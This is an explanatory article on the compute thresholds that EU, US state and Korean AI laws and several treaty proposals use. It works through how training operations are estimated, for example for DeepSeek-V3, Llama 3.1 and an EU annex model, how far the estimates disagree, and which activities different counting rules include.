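# Powers of ten and measurement error in AI compute thresholds

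## What compute thresholds are and which numbers they use

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model or to the company that built it. The European Union, several American states and South Korea use these thresholds to decide which developers must assess their models for serious risks, report accidents or publish safety plans. The amounts are almost always powers of ten. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, California sets one of 10^26, and proposals for international treaties range from 10^22 to 10^27.

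### Operations, powers of ten and the logarithmic scale

The thresholds usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. The models that these laws cover are neural networks, which consist largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this process takes. Chip makers also quote speeds in FLOP per second, and many writers shorten both units to "FLOPs", which causes much confusion between totals and speeds.

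The totals are written as powers of ten because they are too long to write out in full. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion, and 2.3 × 10^25 is 2.3 times as much. Adding one to the exponent (the 25) multiplies the amount by ten, a step known as an order of magnitude. 10^26 is therefore ten times as much as 10^25, though it is easy to read it as only slightly more.

The steps are easier to picture as numbers of chips. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the compute of one model by assuming that an H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would need a little over three weeks. In the same time, a hundred chips would perform 10^23 operations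 and a hundred thousand would perform 10^26. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI treaties, a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, while ten thousand draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can detect.

People who compare amounts this far apart usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. A number's position is its logarithm, the power of ten that produces it, so 10^25 sits at 25 and 10^26 at 26. The point halfway between them is 25.5, or about 3.2 × 10^25, whereas on a linear scale it would be 5.5 × 10^25. The logarithmic scale suits errors that multiply the true figure. If an analyst overestimates a model's compute by a factor of three, the estimate lands about half a step too high, whatever the model's size. A fixed error of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would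 be only 2% of the true figure at 10^27 but twice the true figure at 10^25.

### Why regulators count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for it. The European Commission, the EU executive body that enforces the EU's rules on these models, considered using a list of capabilities and tasks instead but judged it infeasible. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which both tend to make a model more capable, into one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily. Large training runs need months of planning and a reserved stock of chips, so a developer also knows roughly how much compute a model will take before there is a model to test. Compute also tracks cost, since developers pay for chips and for time on them, so a high threshold excludes most small firms and university groups.

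The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". In one of its examples, a model took 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's lower threshold, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can only transcribe speech. Both EU figures are therefore presumptions, which evidence about a particular model can overturn. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP may argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, but the developer bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

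### The thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The EU has two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video counts as a "general-purpose AI model". It appears in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind developers but set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Officials based it on eight models with roughly a billion parameters each, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Their draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records the tenfold increase. The Commission says it raised the threshold because several of the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic and non-profit groups and were not representative of what the law should cover.

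The upper threshold, 10^25, is in the AI Act itself. It applies to cumulative training compute, a wider total that includes activities such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). Above this threshold, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must report its compute to two significant figures. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and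 fining their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American lawmakers set a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train to the federal government, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act all use 10^26, and Illinois's SB 315 appears to as well. The American and Korean entries in the table below are less well sourced than the European ones, so anyone who needs them for compliance should check the enacted texts.

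Thresholds in treaty proposals vary much more widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans for verifying or enforcing an international agreement on AI, four of which name a figure for training compute. They distinguish the level at which a state would license or monitor training from the level at which it would prohibit it. A 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would require monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a global "pause button" would prohibit training above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would both require a licence above 10^25 and prohibit training above 10^27.

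| Rule or proposal | Date | Threshold (FLOP) | Legal status | Consequence above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | July 2025 | 10^23 | Indicative criterion in non-binding guidelines | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Law of 2024; duties since August 2025 | 10^25 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
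| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | No longer in force since January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety framework and incident reports from large developers |
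| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10^26 | In force | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | 10^22 and 10^24 | Treaty proposal | Monitoring above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 | Treaty proposal | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 2025 | 10^25 and 10^27 | Treaty proposals | Licence above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher |

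Regulations and proposals attach different consequences to the same threshold. A developer that crosses 10^25 must notify the EU and run a risk management programme. Under Miotti's or Aguirre's plan, the same developer would need a licence, and under Al Ramiah's it would have to stop. Thresholds for the proposed bans also vary, with the highest a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would ban some training runs that are too small to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

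### Figures that are not powers of ten

A few thresholds are not fixed powers of ten, and the two best-known of these both concern changes to an existing model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a ratio because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of new data is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. A fixed threshold would have caught minor changes to large models and missed thorough changes to small ones.

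If the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as mainly forward-looking.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a similar provision. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations, combined with a training cost of more than $100 million. For a fine-tuned version of a model already above that threshold, the bill set a separate one of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. Both texts thus put the threshold for modifications at roughly a third of a main threshold, or about half a power of ten lower. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues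 would prohibit further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models.

Scher and colleagues also depart from powers of ten in the same draft, where they set the line for monitoring computing installations at 16 H100 chips. An inspector can count chips directly, without estimating how hard anyone has run them. At the Commission's assumed rate, 16 H100s would reach the draft's monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. Two of the other treaty proposals also limit installations, but by speed and in powers of ten: Miotti and colleagues would license those above 10^17 FLOP per second and Aguirre those above 10^18.

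### The status of the 10^25 figure

The Commission can change the EU's upper threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties took effect. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

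An internal note from the following February still listed a review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The "AI Omnibus", an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable.

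No reports of a change to the 10^25 figure had appeared by late November 2026, so it very probably still applied at the start of December. By then, debate in Brussels had partly moved to enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute use.

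If the Commission revises the threshold, the Act does not require it to choose a round number. It could set it at 2.7 × 10^25 as easily as 10^26. This raises the questions of why legislators and treaty drafters keep choosing powers of ten, and whether anyone can count a model's operations accurately enough for a finer number to make a difference.

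## How training operations are estimated and how far the estimates differ

Developers and analysts calculate a model's training compute rather than measuring it directly, and they have two methods. The architecture method uses the model's design and the amount of training data, while the hardware method uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. The EU's guidelines accept either. Each method is a single multiplication, so nearly all the error comes from the numbers that go into it. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, is a good worked example because the company published almost everything that both methods need.

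### The architecture method

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, it turns each token into a prediction of the next one. Almost all of this computation is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations count as 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

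In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. It needs two results for every layer of the network. One is how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines the update. The other is how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs for the layer before. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is:

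C ≈ 6 × P × D

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). Developers sometimes freeze some of a model's parameters, leaving them unchanged while training the rest. Frozen parameters take 4 FLOP instead of 6 because the software can skip the calculation that determines their update, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. D counts a token every time the model processes it. The European Commission's annex describes a developer that trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion.

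DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a large set of small sub-networks called experts. The model sends each token to eight of these, plus one that handles every token. The other experts perform no operations for that token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

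An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times the estimate from active parameters and six times the threshold. The EU's guidelines make this mistake easy to make. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, and only the sentence introducing the formula restricts it to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Erben and colleagues explicitly tell developers to count active parameters.

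### What the short formula leaves out

The formula omits some of the work in the attention layers, where the model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. This work grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues put the full cost of a forward pass at:

2 × P + 2 × layers × context length × width

The context length is the number of tokens the model handles at once, and the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In a transformer (the standard design for language models) of ordinary proportions, the parameter count P is roughly 12 × layers × width². The ratio of the attention term to the main term is then the context length divided by 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues ignored the attention term because their models' width was much larger than a twelfth of the context length.

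The Commission borrowed this condition for a footnote to its formula but replaced the width with the number of parameters. Read literally, the footnote allows the formula to be used at a context of 131,000 tokens for any model with well over 11,000 parameters. Every modern language model has at least millions, so the footnote excludes none of them at that length. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of about 7,000, so it fails the correct condition at 131,000 tokens, where the attention term would be larger than the main one.

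DeepSeek mostly avoided that problem by training on shorter texts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, puts training at about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the short formula. Over the whole training run, the engineers' figure comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more than the short formula gives. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference, since their speed measurements imply that it takes about 30 billion FLOP per token.

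For three other models in the same comparison, the gap is 23% above the short formula for DeepSeek-V2, 1% above for Llama 3.1 405B (a dense model by Meta), and 9% below for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The formula is therefore usually accurate to within 25%, though four models are a small sample and all four figures come from one team.

Estimates based on parameter counts can also be too high for small models, because the parameters include the embedding table, which lists the numbers for every word or word piece the model recognises. Looking up a row in this table takes no arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a widely used database of AI models, calculates the training compute of the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying the model's 213 million parameters by 6 and by the number of tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 38% more.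 The embedding tables hold 62 million of those parameters, and leaving them out removes almost the whole gap.

At the end of each forward pass, the model uses arithmetic to score every entry in its vocabulary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring both these operations and the embedding parameters can systematically bias estimates for small models. This makes little difference in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, because the vocabulary is such a small part of the total.

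The formula works well for large models trained mostly on texts of moderate length. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama 3.1 405B's training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the formula's result for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for roughly 5% of it. Erben and colleagues did a fuller calculation and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference they put at about 6%. This comparison checks the short formula against a longer version of the same method, so it does not show how well the architecture method agrees with the hardware method.

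### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips and some steps can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large training runs.

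DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, each with the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit format. According to Zhao and colleagues, the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip-hours. (DeepSeek's total of 2.79 million hours includes later stages of training.) Chips running at peak speed for that long would perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the short formula's 3.3 × 10^24 implies a utilisation of about 35%.

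The engineers reported two utilisation figures for the same run, both higher than that. When a model learns to predict the next token, each token may only be compared with earlier ones, so half of the attention calculation is not needed. Counting that half raises utilisation from 39% to 44% and the estimate of total training operations by 12%.

The number format can have a larger effect. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format called FP8, in which chips can typically work twice as fast as in 16-bit formats, but its engineers measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. An outsider who used the 8-bit peak and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its annex would get an estimate just below the EU threshold.

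| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Architecture: 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Architecture: engineers' count per token, including attention | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware: reported 39% utilisation | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware: reported 44% utilisation, including the unused half of attention | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Hardware: assumed 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware: assumed 50% utilisation of the 8-bit peak | 9.5 × 10^24 |
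| Architecture: all parameters instead of active ones | 6.0 × 10^25 |

Excluding the two results based on misread inputs, the estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.4, and none is near 10^25 operations.

### How well the methods agree

The exact match between the second and third rows of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers usually calculate utilisation from the architecture. They count the operations, divide by the time the run took, and divide the result by the chips' peak speed. Multiplying that utilisation by the chips' time and peak speed gives the architecture count again. DeepSeek's reported speed of 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip works out at 250 billion FLOP per token, the number its engineers give for the architecture.

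The chip-hours and the peak speed don't have this problem, and multiplying them gives the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. The mistaken figure of 6 × 10^25 for DeepSeek-V3 would have required the chips to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak, or three times their 8-bit peak, so even a rough hardware estimate exposes the error. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers finish with this kind of cross-check, and do a more detailed calculation wherever the two methods disagree by much.

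Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison at a larger scale. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives speeds of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second per chip, depending on the stage of training, and a middle value of 400 yields 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them due to faulty hardware, and said useful training took up more than 90% of the time. The reported hours may include the lost time. If they do, and the loss was close to 10%, the estimate falls to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 14% lower than the first estimate and 5% lower than the second.

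The two methods agree less closely when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that, even then, the methods usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most. In their own comparison, they also got similar results from both methods for models whose developers disclosed all the necessary details. These developers are not a random sample, however, because they tend to describe conventional training runs on hardware they control, which suit both methods.

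### Error bands for outside estimates

Most developers publish far less than DeepSeek did, so others have to estimate the missing figures. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | 90% interval | What usually puts a model there | Interval around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | The developer reports the figure or its inputs, or only utilisation is missing | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
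| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | A further detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 either way | Training time or hardware is itself a guess | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

If only the utilisation figure is missing, a model stays in the "confident" band, since typical values differ by less than a factor of two. For example, the developer of *ImageGPT*, an image model from 2020, reported roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

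Epoch AI's estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, falls in the "likely" band. The model's developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the result by a factor of four. Its entry for OpenAI's GPT-4 is "speculative" because the analysts had only secondhand reports from which to estimate the training time. A "speculative" interval around 10^25 would cover both the EU's upper threshold and the American one.

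The bands are coarse, and in some cases too wide. Epoch AI gives each model one label for three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), based on whichever is least certain. A compute figure can therefore get a wider band than it needs because the dataset is poorly documented. The label "confident" also covers models whose developers reported every detail, for which a factor of three is surely too wide. The analysts assign the bands by judging which details are missing and how much each could matter, so the 90% expresses their confidence rather than a measured success rate.

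### Model H

The missing utilisation figure may have caused an error much larger than a factor of two in one of the estimates in the European Commission's guidelines. "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters, has the highest estimate of the eight unnamed models behind the 10^23 threshold. According to the annex, its developer used 370,000 hours on 80 GB H100 chips, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the assumed 50% utilisation.

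Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the public description of a small model from September 2024, lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip as Model H. The two are very likely the same model, although the Commission has not identified Model H. Meta also gives the inputs for the architecture method: 1.23 billion parameters and "up to" 9 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, rounds the parameters down to a billion and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

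If the architecture figure is right, Meta's chips ran at 5% of their peak speed, far below the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues describe. The chips may have run that slowly. A small model gives each chip little to do between exchanges of data, so the chips in a large cluster can spend most of their time waiting. But Meta did not train this model in the conventional way, and there are at least two other possible explanations for the low figure.

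One is pruning, which Meta used to make the model by cutting parts out of a larger one. If the 370,000 hours include any training before the cuts, the chips were training more than 1.23 billion parameters for part of that time, and the formula undercounts the operations.

The other is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of larger "teacher" models. Meta used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as teachers, and the formula omits the operations needed to run them. Meta lists 86,000 hours separately for generating the teachers' output, which suggests that the 370,000 hours exclude this work. But 86,000 hours seem too few to cover all of it, because running the larger teacher over 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what H100s could supply in that time at their 16-bit peak. Either Meta ran that teacher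 on only part of the data or it counted some of this work in the hours listed as training.

Llama 3.2 3B, the next model up in the same family, has 2.6 times as many parameters, and Meta gives the same token count for it, yet it took only 24% more hours (460,000). If each model's hours consist of a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of parameters, the growing part corresponds to an ordinary utilisation of about 33%, and the fixed part comes to over 300,000 hours per model. Two data points can't establish this, and the pattern fits several causes. For example, running the teacher models takes the same compute whatever the size of the student, but a cluster that is mostly waiting for data would also take about as long to train a small model as a somewhat larger one.

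The model's legal position depends on which explanation is right. If the chips were mostly idle, the Commission's estimate is ten times too high, and training took fewer than 10^23 operations. If the chips were being used for the teacher models or for the larger model before pruning, they did perform more operations than the formula gives, and the legal position depends on which of those operations the law counts.

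The 10^23 threshold doesn't depend much on Model H. With the lower figure, the median of the eight estimates falls only from about 1.55 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23. The annex contains one other hardware estimate, for an image model that used 200,000 hours on A100 chips. That estimate is almost exactly 10^23 at the assumed 50% utilisation, and would be 6.5 × 10^22 at 30%.

Model H also suggests that Epoch AI's narrowest band can be too narrow. An analyst who knew the chip type and the hours, but not the utilisation, would normally call the estimate "confident" and allow for a factor of three. For Model H, the methods differ by a factor of ten. If low utilisation was the cause, Epoch AI's rule of counting operations from the architecture whenever possible would have avoided the problem.

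### What developers know and what outsiders have to assume

A developer has the inputs for both methods. It knows how many parameters are active, how many tokens it has used and how long the texts were, and it can run software that counts the operations in each part of the model. It also has a strong commercial reason to track its chips closely. Its estimates can still differ, mostly over the same questions as for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B: whether to include attention, how to treat its unused half, and how much of the recorded time was downtime. These differences range from 5% to 25%, within the 30% margin that the EU allows. Erben and colleagues caution that even a developer's figure is approximate, because chip drivers and the software that translates code into chip instructions can change the number of operations. Unusual training methods can lead to larger errors, as the case of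 Model H suggests.

Before training, the developer has only plans to estimate from. The architecture method works well at this stage because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance. The hardware method requires a forecast of utilisation, which can change during a long run. Utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 and 38% with long texts.

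Outsiders can estimate training operations most accurately when a model has published parameter and token counts. The architecture method is then almost as accurate for them as it is for the developer, provided that the published numbers are correct and they know how the developer trained the model. Meta's "up to" 9 trillion tokens, for instance, is an upper limit, so the true count may be lower. Some sources also count a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation, and an analyst who doesn't notice will be wrong by a factor of two.

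This difference in access explains why two groups of experts prefer different methods. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture, because outsiders rarely have a reliable utilisation figure. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, because they assume a developer knows its own utilisation and would rather not reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. Companies that rent out chips could help a regulator check the number of chips and the hours, but they would be less able to confirm what the chips were doing. When several processes share a chip, even its owner can't measure the utilisation of each one.

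For the most secretive developers, neither method works without guesses about the hardware or the model. Epoch AI then sometimes works backwards from test results. Its analysts collect scores for models whose training compute they know, fit a curve of score against compute for each test, and read off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated. Developers differ in how much performance they get from each operation, so the analysts try to compare models of similar efficiency. To estimate compute for leading language models of 2024, they used only comparison models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. These estimates are of little use for judging whether compute predicts ability, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from studies of that question. A regulator who used one to apply a compute threshold would be measuring capability and converting it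 into operations.

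## How the choice of what to count changes the total

The estimates compared so far differ mainly because someone lacked information about the training run. This is measurement error, the gap between an estimate and the true count when everyone agrees on what to count. A perfect meter on every chip would remove it, but people would still have to decide which recorded operations belong in the model's total. The published rules for this differ enough to change a total by a factor of three.

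Model H, if it is Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, is a small example. The short formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but running the larger teacher model over just a tenth of the data would have taken another 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Including those operations brings the total to nearly twice the EU's lower threshold.

The EU has begun to use its new enforcement powers. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

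### Four sets of counting rules

A counting rule determines which operations belong in the total. The European Commission has two, both in the annex to its guidelines. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP, it counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. It warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

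In a study that advises the Commission but does not bind it, Erben and colleagues count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second criterion separates work that is useful only for this model from work that another developer could reuse, such as preparing a dataset.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, published its recommendations for measuring training compute in a May 2024 *Issue Brief*. The brief is the shortest of the four and has no specific rules for synthetic data, reinforcement learning or teacher models. It allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

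In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, whether or not it went into the final model. The two main exceptions are open resources that the developer got for free from others and work done only to reduce risks to society. They wrote partly in response to the Forum, whose exclusions they consider loopholes.

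The table applies each group's general principle where it has no specific rule, and says "unclear" where the principle doesn't settle the matter.

| Does it count? | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No, if others could reuse the data | Unclear | Yes |
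| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | Usually no | Unclear | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No | No, if the teacher is frozen | Unclear | Yes, unless it is someone else's open model |
| Recomputed activations | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Discarded versions | No, if people only learned from them | No | No | Yes |
| Separately trained models combined into one | Sum | Sum or largest, depending on the technique | Sum, if trained further together | Sum |
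| Low-precision operations | Same as any other | Same, with a possible exception for 1-bit models | Same as any other | Unclear |

Most of these choices had little effect on the total when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, then took 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Everyone counts pre-training, but the disputed items have grown since then.

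### Synthetic data and discarded samples

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. The preamble to the AI Act names it as part of cumulative training compute, so the European Commission had little choice but to include it. Developers must count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data.

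Erben and colleagues acknowledge the wording of the Act but would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare this data to text written by people, which also keeps its value after the training run and can be used to train other models. They add that auditors would struggle to find synthetic text in a dataset and trace it to the model that wrote it, and that developers who generate their own data should not be worse off than those who buy it. Discarded samples are another difficulty, because one developer may keep one answer in ten while another keeps one in a hundred, so similar samples can represent very different amounts of compute.

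The Commission's rule solves this last problem for developers that generate their own data, because they can count everything they ran. It works less well when the data comes from someone else's closed model. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which it calls a relatively extreme case. Much of that data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, so an outsider would have to guess how much compute each forward pass used. A rule that counts more activities can therefore increase measurement error. Casper and colleagues accept this and would let developers estimate such compute from its market price.

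The Commission's rule also draws an awkward line between discarded samples, which count, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data, which do not count if the developer discards the results. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of data and trains on only one. If the other nine were part of a selection process, the compute for all ten counts. If they were failed experiments, only a tenth of it does. The operations are the same in both cases, and the developer is the one who describes them.

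Epoch AI says current counting rules do not neatly cover newer ways of using models to prepare training data. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Other developers use models to filter or rewrite existing data. Epoch AI's own database leaves out synthetic data and counts only pre-training and post-training (everything done to the model after pre-training), so its totals can be lower than the ones EU law requires even when every input is exact.

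### Reinforcement learning and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it heavily to train models that reason at length before answering. All four sets of rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning because it changes the final model's parameters, but estimates based on pre-training alone omit this compute.

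The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, according to Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues also use 20% for the closely related R1, but as a share of the whole compute budget. For a model pre-trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, reinforcement learning would add 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the first definition and 2.25 × 10^24 under the second.

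These figures are from 2025, and the share for leading models has probably risen since. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning training that used a tenth as much compute as pre-training would catch up within about half a year. Growth that fast can't last, because developers would run out of chips, but Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon take up most of the total.

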